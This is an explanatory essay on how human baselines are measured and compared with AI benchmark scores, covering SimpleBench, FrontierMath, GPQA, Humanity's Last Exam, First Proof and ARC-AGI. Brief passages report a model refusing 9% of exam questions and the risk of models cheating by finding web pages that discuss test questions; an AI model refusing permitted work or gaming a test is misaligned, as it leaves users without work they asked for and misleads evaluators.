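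Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers introducing tests that ask questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, 28 gave a human score without saying how many people had produced it, and 21 gave both the score and the number of people. Only one paper stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the resolution of their screens. The researchers point out that the original studies may have been careful even if the papers omit these details, but a reader can't tell.

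Some well-known claims of superhuman performance rest on baselines with similar gaps. Cowley and colleagues checked the sources for a report that language models had overtaken people on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks. For some of the tests, they couldn't find out how many people had taken them, how the researchers had recruited those people, or how much their scores varied. Another such claim, about classifying images, relied on a study that used one person's performance as the human baseline.

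### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each. They test common sense about space, time and social situations, and many contain a trick. A model's score is its average over five runs of the full set. The human score of 83.7% comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a software company's summary, says each person answered 25 random questions and describes the nine as native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics.

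SimpleBench was introduced as a test on which ordinary people outperformed every model. This was clearly true at first, when OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. By November 2025, the best model listed on SimpleBench's website, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had reached 76.4%. The website later listed Claude Fable, at 81.9%, as the best model that people still outperformed. That claim has since been crossed out, as have the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models". Tabbit's copy of the September 2026 leaderboard, which Tabbit could not recheck against the original, shows Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%.

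How much can nine people show about a gap of a few points? Suppose that individual scores had a standard deviation of 8 points. This is an assumption for illustration, not a published figure. For nine people, the 95% confidence interval around the average is

83.7 ± 2.31 × 8/√9 ≈ 83.7 ± 6.2,

or about 77.5% to 89.9%. Claude Fable's 81.9% falls inside this range, so the test couldn't show that people were better than that model. The 86.6% of its successor falls inside too. SimpleBench was right to withdraw its claim, but anyone who reads the withdrawal as proof that AI has overtaken people is making the same mistake in the other direction.

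A standard deviation of 8 points may be too low. If each person answered 25 questions, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of √(0.837 × 0.163/25), or about 7.4 points, even if all nine were equally good. If their abilities also had a standard deviation of 8 points, the combined standard deviation would be nearly 11 points and the margin of error would exceed 8 points. The interval also doesn't account for any bias in who took part.

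Still, nine people were enough when the best model trailed by 42 points, because no plausible error in the human score could have closed that gap. The baseline became inadequate only as models approached it. With a standard deviation of 8 points, it would take nearly 80 people to tell 83.7% from 81.9%. A human baseline is easiest to collect when a benchmark is new, but it needs to be most precise years later, when the original participants are no longer available.

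### FrontierMath and its eight teams

FrontierMath had 300 problems in 2025, ranging from advanced undergraduate work to problems that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, invited about forty people to a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Entrants had to show exceptional ability, for example with a PhD or a strong record in student competitions. The organizers formed eight teams of four or five and gave them 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Teams could search the internet and write code, but they could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150.

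The choice of problems helped the human participants. No mathematician has some knowledge of every branch of mathematics, as a model does, and the organizers wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge. They picked seven general problems that a bright undergraduate could attempt and sixteen advanced ones in fields that suited the participants. They dropped an eighth general problem because one participant had written it.

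The AI was OpenAI's o4-mini at medium reasoning effort, then among the best systems on the benchmark. It solved five problems, each of which was also solved by at least one team.

| Who represents people | Problems solved, out of 23 | The model's 5 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | About 4.4 (19%) | Slightly ahead |
| Teams at the top of the usual range | 6 (26%) | One behind |
| All eight teams pooled | 8 (35%) | Three behind |

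The pooled score counts a problem as solved if any team solved it. Epoch AI considers this too generous, because people got up to eight attempts at each problem and the model got one. But it thinks the average team score is too harsh, because no team had experts in all four advanced fields. It estimates that a fair human score on these problems is about 20–30%, and the model's 22% is in that range.

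Pooling the eight teams' results raised the human score to only 35%. If each team had had a 19% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, the pooled score would have been about 81%, or 1 − (1 − 0.19)⁸. The teams mostly solved the same problems, and no team solved fifteen of the problems.

None of these comparisons is statistically firm. The pooled teams solved every problem the model solved, plus three more. If both sides were equally good, three such differences would all favor the same side a quarter of the time. The model's lead over the average team was smaller than a single problem.

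The time limit probably hurt the people more than the model. Epoch AI describes a typical problem in the benchmark as taking a specialist several hours. A team had less than 12 minutes per problem if it worked on them one at a time, or about 50 to 60 minutes of one member's time if it divided them up. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thought people might do substantially better with more time, as they have on machine-learning tasks.

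The 23 competition problems were also harder overall than the full benchmark, because research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI therefore calculated human scores separately for each level of difficulty and weighted them by that level's share of the full benchmark. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled teams' score to 52%, and Epoch AI settled on a human baseline "somewhere between 30-50%".

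The same adjustment predicts a score of 37% for o4-mini on the full benchmark, but the model had actually scored 19%. The easier problems in the competition may have been unusually easy for their level. If the adjustment inflated the human scores by the same proportion, the average team would have scored about 15% on the full benchmark and the pooled teams about 27%. The model's 19% would then be above the average team's score, whereas it is well below the 30% that Epoch AI calculated. This correction is crude, since people and models find different problems easy, but it shows that the competition can't settle who was ahead on the full benchmark.

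The dispute over the human range is now historical, because a model has reached the top of the proposed range. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the main set. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to every problem in this set and to most of the solutions. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the hardest tier, for which the competition provides no human score, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%.

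In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the problems that addressed errors in 42% of them, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the 23 competition problems were typical, around ten contained some error. Not every error makes an answer wrong, but some of the fifteen problems that nobody solved may have been impossible to get right.

### GPQA and the composite expert

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gets its human score in a third way. Each question went to people who had, or were working toward, a PhD in its subject. The 2023 GPQA paper reported that these experts answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they clearly recognized afterwards. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could use the internet and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

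The 65% expert score combines the results of different specialists, each answering questions in their own field. A physicist taking the whole exam would be an expert on only some of the questions, and would probably score between 34% and 65%. Unlike FrontierMath's pooled score, the expert score doesn't count a question as solved whenever anyone gets it right. This makes it a reasonable standard for someone who could consult a specialist on each question, but a model that scores 60% would already be more useful than most individual scientists for questions outside their own field.

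Researchers now mostly use a smaller version called GPQA Diamond. Its designers favored questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, and this selection raises experts' scores and lowers non-experts' scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists GPQA Diamond among the benchmarks on which models have recently reached or approached the human baseline.

### The chart of AI against human baselines

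Many people know human baselines only from a chart where a line for each benchmark rises toward a horizontal line marked "human performance" and crosses it. The first version appeared in 2021. Its creators were promoting a system for constantly updating tests and wanted to show how quickly fixed benchmarks became saturated. The chart soon became a popular illustration of progress in AI.

Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update by some of the same people, explains how to put different tests on one scale. A result X becomes

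(X − Human) / |Start − Human|,

where "Human" is the human baseline and "Start" is the best AI score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The first AI score is therefore always −1 and the human score is always 0. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* multiplies the result by 100, so that its lines start at −100. Its data end in 2023.

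The rescaling makes it easy to see when AI passed the human score on a benchmark, but the height of a line is hard to interpret. Suppose people score 90% on two tests and a new model scores 91% on both. If the first AI score was 40% on one test and 86% on the other, the new model appears at +2 on the first and +25 on the second. The same one-point lead looks about twelve times as large on the second test only because its first AI score was closer to the human score.

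The human line is also drawn as if the score were exact. If o1-preview's 41.7% on SimpleBench is the starting point, Claude Fable's 81.9% would appear at −4, just below the human line. With the assumed interval of 77.5% to 89.9% for the human score, Claude Fable could be anywhere from about −17 to +12. A chart could show this uncertainty with a band instead of a line, but many published baselines don't include the information needed to draw one.

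That single line also stands for a different group of people on each test. SuperGLUE is on the chart, so the missing details that Cowley and colleagues noticed apply to its zero. The labels are also much broader than the tests. Our World in Data calls SQuAD 1.1, a set of questions about short passages, "Reading comprehension", and calls MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, "General knowledge tests". A line that crosses zero shows only that a model passed the human score on one of these tests.

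Stanford HAI instead shows each year's best model as a percentage of the human baseline. This avoids the arbitrary starting point, but it distorts both ends of the scale. A model guessing at random on SimpleBench would score about 17%, which is 20% of the human score. Near the top, if people score 98% and a model scores 99%, the chart shows 101%, although the model makes half as many mistakes. Raw scores with the human range marked beside them would be more informative.

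### Does a low score mean low ability?

Even a carefully measured score could reflect how the test was given. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, bases this objection on a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But they stare longer when researchers show them an object that seems to float without support, which suggests that they expected it to fall and that their clumsiness had hidden what they knew.

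Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give machines human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. An example of the second involves image classifiers that confidently labeled patterns of visual noise as objects such as a crossword puzzle. People thought these labels absurd, but the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.

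*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a more recent case, involving language models. Researchers found that people beat models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better. The original result was accurate for that experiment but a poor guide to whether people could handle the grammar better than models.

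An obvious objection is that this argument can excuse any failure, because a defender can always blame the prompt or the answer format and insist that the model has the ability. In a dispute over analogies, for example, models completed letter patterns as well as people but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy, but defenders answered that the shuffled version required counting letters, which the models did badly for unrelated reasons.

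Millière and Rathkopf try to limit such excuses by counting a difficulty as a side issue only if it lowers performance and is separate from the ability under test. *Just aware enough* (2026) describes a further condition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin: a model has an ability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Under that definition, a single lucky success or an answer memorized from the training data doesn't establish an ability.

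The best protection is to remove the supposed obstacle and test again. Sometimes the gap remains. Firestone describes image-recognition networks that could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same, which people do effortlessly. Poor eyesight couldn't explain the gap, because people succeeded, and neither could the answer options, because both had the same two. He accepted it as a real difference between those networks and people. The argument about competence can therefore be proved wrong, as long as its defenders say in advance which obstacle they blame.

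Test conditions can also lower human scores. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored only 60.6% in the best of four conditions, choosing between two answers. They saw the images at a fixed size and could not zoom in. Many models beat them, but the participants probably scored low because the details were too small to see on their screens.

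The opposite error is to overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, or scoring a machine against an inflated idea of human competence. FrontierMath's pooled score carries some of this risk. It comes closer than the average score to showing what people can do in principle, but no team at the competition solved all eight of those problems.

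Whether performance or competence matters more depends on the claim. A hospital choosing a system to read scans needs to know how well it performs with the hospital's own images and software. A claim that AI cannot do something is about competence, because a better prompt or harness may soon refute it.

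## Humanity's Last Exam: a test named as the last

SimpleBench's human score comes from nine people, and FrontierMath's from about forty. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the most widely quoted AI benchmarks since its release in January 2025, has no measured human score. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, built the exam because leading models had passed 90% on older academic tests. Its 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are mathematical. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires the model to translate a Roman tombstone inscription written in Palmyrene script.

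### Choosing questions that models fail

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 people wrote questions for the exam, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions. Every question needed a short answer that a computer could grade and a quick internet search would not find.

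Contributors first had to try each question on leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model succeeded, because that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this screen. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors refine these and narrowed them to about 6,000, from which the organizers and expert reviewers approved the final 2,500. The organizers also keep a private set of questions to check whether a model has merely learned the public ones.

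A screen of this kind guarantees low first scores, however able the models are. Imagine a model that answers half of all candidate questions correctly. On the easier half of the questions it succeeds 90% of the time, and on the harder half 10% of the time. If the organizers keep only the questions it gets wrong on one attempt, they keep a tenth of the easier half and nine-tenths of the harder half. When the model takes the resulting exam, its expected score is

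0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The model's score has fallen from 50% to 18%, although the model has not changed. Screening against several models at once lowers the scores further. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the first scores were low "partially by design" and warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

Those scores also leave out the rejected attempts. Only about a fifth of attempts got through, so the models could probably answer much of what experts first thought of asking. The exact share is unknown because some attempts may have been reworked versions of the same question.

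Still, the screening doesn't account for all of the difficulty. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the screening, scored only 8.5% on the questions without images. The questions were hard for that whole generation of models, which tended to fail on similar ones.

The first scores are a much poorer guide to how far the models were behind people. Every question came from someone who believed they knew the answer, and nearly every question was one that all the models had already got wrong. A gap between people and AI was therefore certain before anyone took the exam. Collecting questions that o1 could answer and a group of professors could not would have guaranteed a gap in the other direction.

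### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, and o1 scored 8.0%. Their scores were slightly different at the exam's release in January 2025 because it then had more than 3,000 questions. Within weeks, OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web before answering, reached 26.6%, according to Fortune (2025). The exam's creators had thought a model could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. That forecast was slightly too early for models working without tools. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports a score of 48.4%, which was still the highest in mid-February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

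R&D World (2026) collected scores both without and with tools in June 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the latest scores with tools.

| Model | Date or version | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Finished exam | 2.7% | – |
| o1 | Finished exam | 8.0% | – |
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | – | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 48.4% | – |
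| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late 2026 | – | 57.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | – | 74.2% |

The two columns describe different tests. Without tools, a model has to rely on its training and its own reasoning. With tools, it can search the web and run code, which added 5.5 points for Mythos 5 and 10.8 for GPT-5.5. Searching also lets a model cheat by finding websites that discuss the exam's questions. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's procedure for an earlier model, the company blocked known sites of this kind, had a second model read the transcripts, and marked any answer that came from such a site as wrong.

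Later models may also have seen the public questions in training, so Phan and colleagues list models released after the exam separately. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) complains more broadly that developers tune their models for leaderboards, which it compares to cramming. Neither problem alone can explain a rise from 2.7% to 74.2%, but both make the last few percentage points of any lead hard to interpret.

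A low score can also have causes other than ignorance. When the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the exam to Claude Fable 5, the model refused 9% of the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. It still scored 53%, the highest result the company had recorded. GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems but scored only 57.2% on this exam, even with tools, so difficult reasoning is evidently not the only obstacle for models on this exam. Obscure facts probably account for some of the missing points, and mistakes in the answer key certainly do.

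### Wrong answers in the key

The screen used to remove easy questions also let through questions with wrong answers. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the screen.

For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answers. If models can answer 80% of the other 950, the screen removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps the 50 faulty ones, assuming no model makes the same mistake as the contributor. Wrong answers then make up 21% of the remaining questions, up from 5%. Reviewers could have removed many of them, but the organizers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on a question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

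FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, examined the exam's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology, using one of its agents and independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. In their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, Phan and colleagues found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough. They argue that several reviewers are necessary, because one may know of a decades-old paper that the others have missed.

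Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam. If all the disputed answers are wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 84.6%. Claude Fable 5.2 is 26 points short of a perfect score but only about 10 points short of that ceiling. A score well above the ceiling would be suspicious, because a model could reach it only by reproducing mistakes in the answer key.

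The ceiling is uncertain. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. The corrections also covered ambiguous wording, formatting and faulty explanations, so not every corrected question necessarily had a wrong answer. But the mistakes did lower scores. Eight leading models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong.

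### Who could pass the exam?

*ReThinker* (2026), a paper about a system for scientific reasoning, puts the average score for human experts above 90%, and Live Science puts it at around 90% for experts in their own fields. Phan and colleagues report no such measurement, and both figures are hard to reconcile with their audit. If about 15% of the official answers are wrong, an expert who answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

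No person or panel is known to have taken the whole exam. The closest thing to a human attempt was the audit, in which students from top American universities worked through two samples of 200 questions to find errors. The researchers published a rate of disagreement, not the students' scores.

No individual could do well on the exam. A specialist who answered 90% of the questions in one of a hundred equally large subjects, and none of the others, would score 0.9%, below GPT-4o's score. Even a mathematician who could answer 90% of the questions in every branch of mathematics would reach only about 37%, half of Claude Fable 5.2's score. If AI is compared with the best individual, it is almost certainly far ahead, and may have been since the exam came out.

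"Expert-level" must therefore refer to a composite of many specialists, as GPQA's human score does. But GPQA tested specialists who had not written the questions, whereas Humanity's Last Exam has only its contributors, who each knew the answers to their own questions. A real baseline would need several other specialists in each subject to answer a sample of questions, with a stated time limit and the same web access as the models. Until someone collects one, nobody can say whether such specialists would score above or below 74.2%.

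People may have had one clear advantage over the early models in recognizing when they didn't know an answer. A mathematician asked about hummingbird tendons would probably admit to not knowing. Phan and colleagues prompted each model to give a confidence score with every answer, then compared the scores with how often the answers were right. The typical gap was 89 percentage points for GPT-4o and 50 for GPT-5, which was released later in 2025.

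### What a high score would show

The exam's name suggests a larger claim than its creators make. The original preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), described it as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". Closed-ended means each question has a single answer fixed in advance. In the 2026 version, Phan and colleagues dropped the word "final" and mostly used the initials HLE. They also plan a regularly updated edition, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach the ceiling of the original.

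Phan and colleagues say that high accuracy on the exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers, along with up-to-date scientific knowledge. They say it would not by itself suggest that a system could do research on its own or was artificial general intelligence.

News reports often went further. Fortune suggested that deep research's score of 26.6% might put AI more than a quarter of the way to surpassing the boundaries of human knowledge. The Independent (2025) described the exam as a test for superintelligence. But people supplied every answer, so even a perfect score could show only that one system knew what a thousand people knew between them. That would be extraordinary, but it would not take AI past the boundary of human knowledge.

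### From the Olympiad to unpublished proofs

Mathematics can avoid some of these difficulties because experts can check a proof even if they could not have found it. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has six problems worth seven points each. Its organizers choose the problems to challenge students rather than to defeat models, and the students' scores provide a human baseline every year.

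In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2025) quotes the Olympiad's president confirming the result. None of the AI systems that won gold that year solved the sixth problem. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem in that year's contest. In July several systems scored a perfect 42. These systems matched the highest score any student could get, but the contest can't measure how much further they could have gone.

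A group of mathematicians had meanwhile started First Proof, a test built from problems that arose in their colleagues' research. The contributors had solved the problems but had not published the solutions, so no model could have read them. After an informal trial in February 2026, the organizers ran a stricter version, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Four AI systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. Thirty mathematicians graded the anonymous solutions much as they would review papers for a journal. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

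The best system, from a team at ETH Zurich, solved six problems. It used ChatGPT to write solutions and a "council" of three companies' chatbots to criticize and improve them. Together, the four systems solved seven. For each of two others, at least one system produced an approach that might have worked after substantial repair. None made real progress on the last, a geometry problem.

Castelvecchi (2026) reported these results in *Nature* under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, and Scientific American covered them in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The comparison in the first headline is weaker than it sounds. People scored ten out of ten because the organizers accepted only problems that their contributors had solved. The contributors were not tested on problems from other fields or limited to 24 hours. They had also tried the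 problems on several models for up to 30 minutes, and the models solved none of the ten. This screen removed only two candidates, so it was much gentler than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, but it also made the test harder for models.

The contributors' estimates of their own effort are more informative than the ten out of ten. Larry Guth spent about two weeks, at a third of his working time, on the geometry problem that no system solved. Three other mathematicians needed four to five weeks for a problem about random processes, but one AI system solved it with a different approach that impressed the referees. The time people need for a problem is evidently a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the published literature.

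Another problem was certainly easier for the AI systems because it was close to published work. Richard Schwartz had adapted it from a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that he had worked on intermittently for about four years. He expected someone who didn't know his published proof might need years to solve it. Three systems solved the new version by translating that proof, and several solutions copied phrases from his paper without citing it. The referees also noticed that AI solutions often gave great detail on routine steps and little on the hardest ones.

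All of this describes the public models of spring 2026. The rules excluded Google's specialized mathematics system and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and stronger public models have appeared since.

### Problems that no person had solved

An open problem is harder still, because nobody knows the answer. AI systems solved a growing number of them in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model settled a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, as Castelvecchi reports. By mid-August, AI agents had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, according to Planned Obsolescence. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had already helped solve long-standing problems. The AI-assisted work on the Navier–Stokes equations dates from the same autumn.

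Problems like these avoid two weaknesses of Humanity's Last Exam. A computer can check the proof, so there is no answer key that could contain mistakes. And a model can't have memorized a solution that didn't exist, although it may have read about promising approaches.

The human baseline on an open problem is zero because a problem that someone had solved would not be on the list. That zero can also reflect very different amounts of effort, since generations of mathematicians have worked on some open problems and perhaps five people have considered others. A useful report would therefore replace the baseline with a history of who had tried the problem and for how long. Solving a problem that people had worked on for decades is strong evidence of superhuman ability on that problem, while solving one that nobody had tried may show only that AI was the first to try.

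Counting solved problems also leaves out the failures. A company that sets its agents to work on a thousand open questions and announces twelve solutions has a success rate of 1.2%, but readers may hear only about the twelve. A list fixed in advance prevents this. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems on such a list, kept by Epoch AI, for a score of 3%, according to the software company MindStudio. Even this score cannot be compared with a human one in the usual way, because people have not solved the remaining 97% either, and some of those problems may have no solution of the kind anyone is looking for.

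Open problems can show that AI is ahead of people, but not that it is behind. Humanity's Last Exam and First Proof have the opposite limitation. Every problem in them comes with a human solution, so AI can at best tie with the people who supplied the solutions. A fairer contest would start with problems that neither side had solved and count how many each solved within a year. This would be hard to run now, because many mathematicians use AI in their work and few would want to give it up for a year to serve as the baseline.

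Such a contest would still cover only part of what mathematicians do. Abouzaid and colleagues think finding good questions and definitions is at least as important as proving theorems, but they have no concrete proposal for testing how well AI finds such questions or definitions.

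## ARC-AGI: puzzles people find easy and machines found hard

Humanity's Last Exam and research mathematics require knowledge that takes years to acquire. The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles and games, to require almost no such knowledge. People could solve the tasks without training, while AI did badly on them for years. On the newest version, the best AI score rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in just over five months of 2026.

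### Measuring how quickly a system learns

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system can become very good at one task through enormous amounts of practice, as Go programs do, so a high score on that task doesn't show that it would learn a different one well. By this definition, a player who masters an unfamiliar game in ten minutes is more intelligent than one who needs ten hours.

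Such a test needs tasks that nobody has practiced and that don't reward knowing more facts. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, says the tasks assume only "core knowledge". This includes knowing that objects persist and understanding symmetry and the difference between inside and outside.

ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair contains several green outlines, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grid, yellow fills the closed outlines and the others stay empty. Real tasks take people about 30 seconds on average.

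ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks combine several steps. In another invented example, small colored shapes in one corner of the grid have one, two or three holes, and the rest of the grid contains large gray shapes. The test-taker has to give each gray shape the color of the small shape with the same number of holes, without being told that the corner is a key. ARC-AGI-2 tasks take people about five minutes each.

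ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games on March 25, 2026. The games come with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Players have to discover how to move, what they are trying to reach and how the guards behave. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. Every game has at least six levels. The first works as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

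By the time the games appeared, AI had made rapid progress on the puzzles. The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks. General-purpose models made real progress only in late 2024, with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. On ARC-AGI-2, the best contest entry of 2025 scored 24%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

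The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from practice on similar puzzles. ARC-AGI files store colors as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor this color code, but the model used the code correctly in its reasoning. Developers can also use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions by computer and train a model on them. This works even if no test questions leak, but the puzzles are then no longer new to the model, so a high score is weaker evidence that it learns efficiently.

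### How moves become a score

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning by counting actions, which are moves that affect the game. Thinking between moves isn't counted. The score, called relative human action efficiency, takes four steps to calculate.

1. **Set the human yardstick, h.** About ten people play each game for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize ranks those who completed it by how few actions they used, and takes the median player. If an even number completed it, the slower of the middle two is the yardstick, so with four finishers it is third place.
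2. **Score the level.** If the AI completes the level in a actions, its level score is S = min(1.15, (h/a)²). An unfinished level scores zero.
3. **Score the game.** Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. If the AI completes the first k of n levels, its game score is the smaller of (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ)/(1 + 2 + … + n) and (1 + 2 + … + k)/(1 + 2 + … + n).
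4. **Average the scores of all the games.**

Suppose five people complete the fifth level of a six-level game, in 22, 26, 30, 41 and 70 actions. The yardstick is 30. An AI that takes 40 actions scores (30/40)², or 56%. It would score 25% with 60 actions and 4% with 150. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the yardstick, so no completed level can score much below 4%. An AI that takes 25 actions gets the maximum of 115%. (The formula in the technical report also squares the 1.15, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115% as the limit.) The fifth level carries 5/21 of the weight in this game, so a score of 56% on it adds about 13 points out of 100.

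The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks half credit is too generous for an AI that needs twice as many actions as a person. Squaring makes low scores look worse than they may be. A system that completed every level of every game with three times the human number of actions would score only 11%.

Extra credit on one level can make up for a weaker level, but no game score can exceed 100%. An AI that needs half as many actions as people therefore gets the same score as one that needs exactly as many.

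ARC Prize originally measured scores against the second-best of about ten players. According to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), it switched to the median on April 14, three weeks after launch. It did so after noticing that on at least one level a lucky early choice could decide who got the lowest count. The switch and an increase in the limit on level scores from 100% to 115% together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

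### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that most human attempts at the 25 public games failed. Many readers would wrongly take the 100% figure to mean that an ordinary person finishes nearly all the games.

| Game | Plays | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
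| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| dc22 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

Only one of the 25 games was completed by everyone who tried it, and in 15 of them fewer than half of the players succeeded. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder for both people and AI, so their completion rates are probably even lower.

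The 100% follows from how the foundation chose the games. It tested 414 candidates and kept only games that at least two people had completed, revising or dropping the rest. Humanity's Last Exam did the reverse, keeping questions that models had failed. Both selections guaranteed the headline result before the official comparison began.

Two successes in ten is a low bar. If only 15% of people can complete a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers do so is

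1 − 0.85¹⁰ − 10 × 0.15 × 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.46.

Nearly half of such games would pass. The 100% is a pooled score, like the one for FrontierMath's eight teams, but it requires two successes instead of one. No individual is known to have completed every game. Participants attempted about nine in a 90-minute session.

The earlier versions have similar human scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who attempted the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and that together they solved every task. Two to ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two solved it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post arguing that models had already overtaken the people tested, discusses why sometimes only two to five of nine people found the intended solution.

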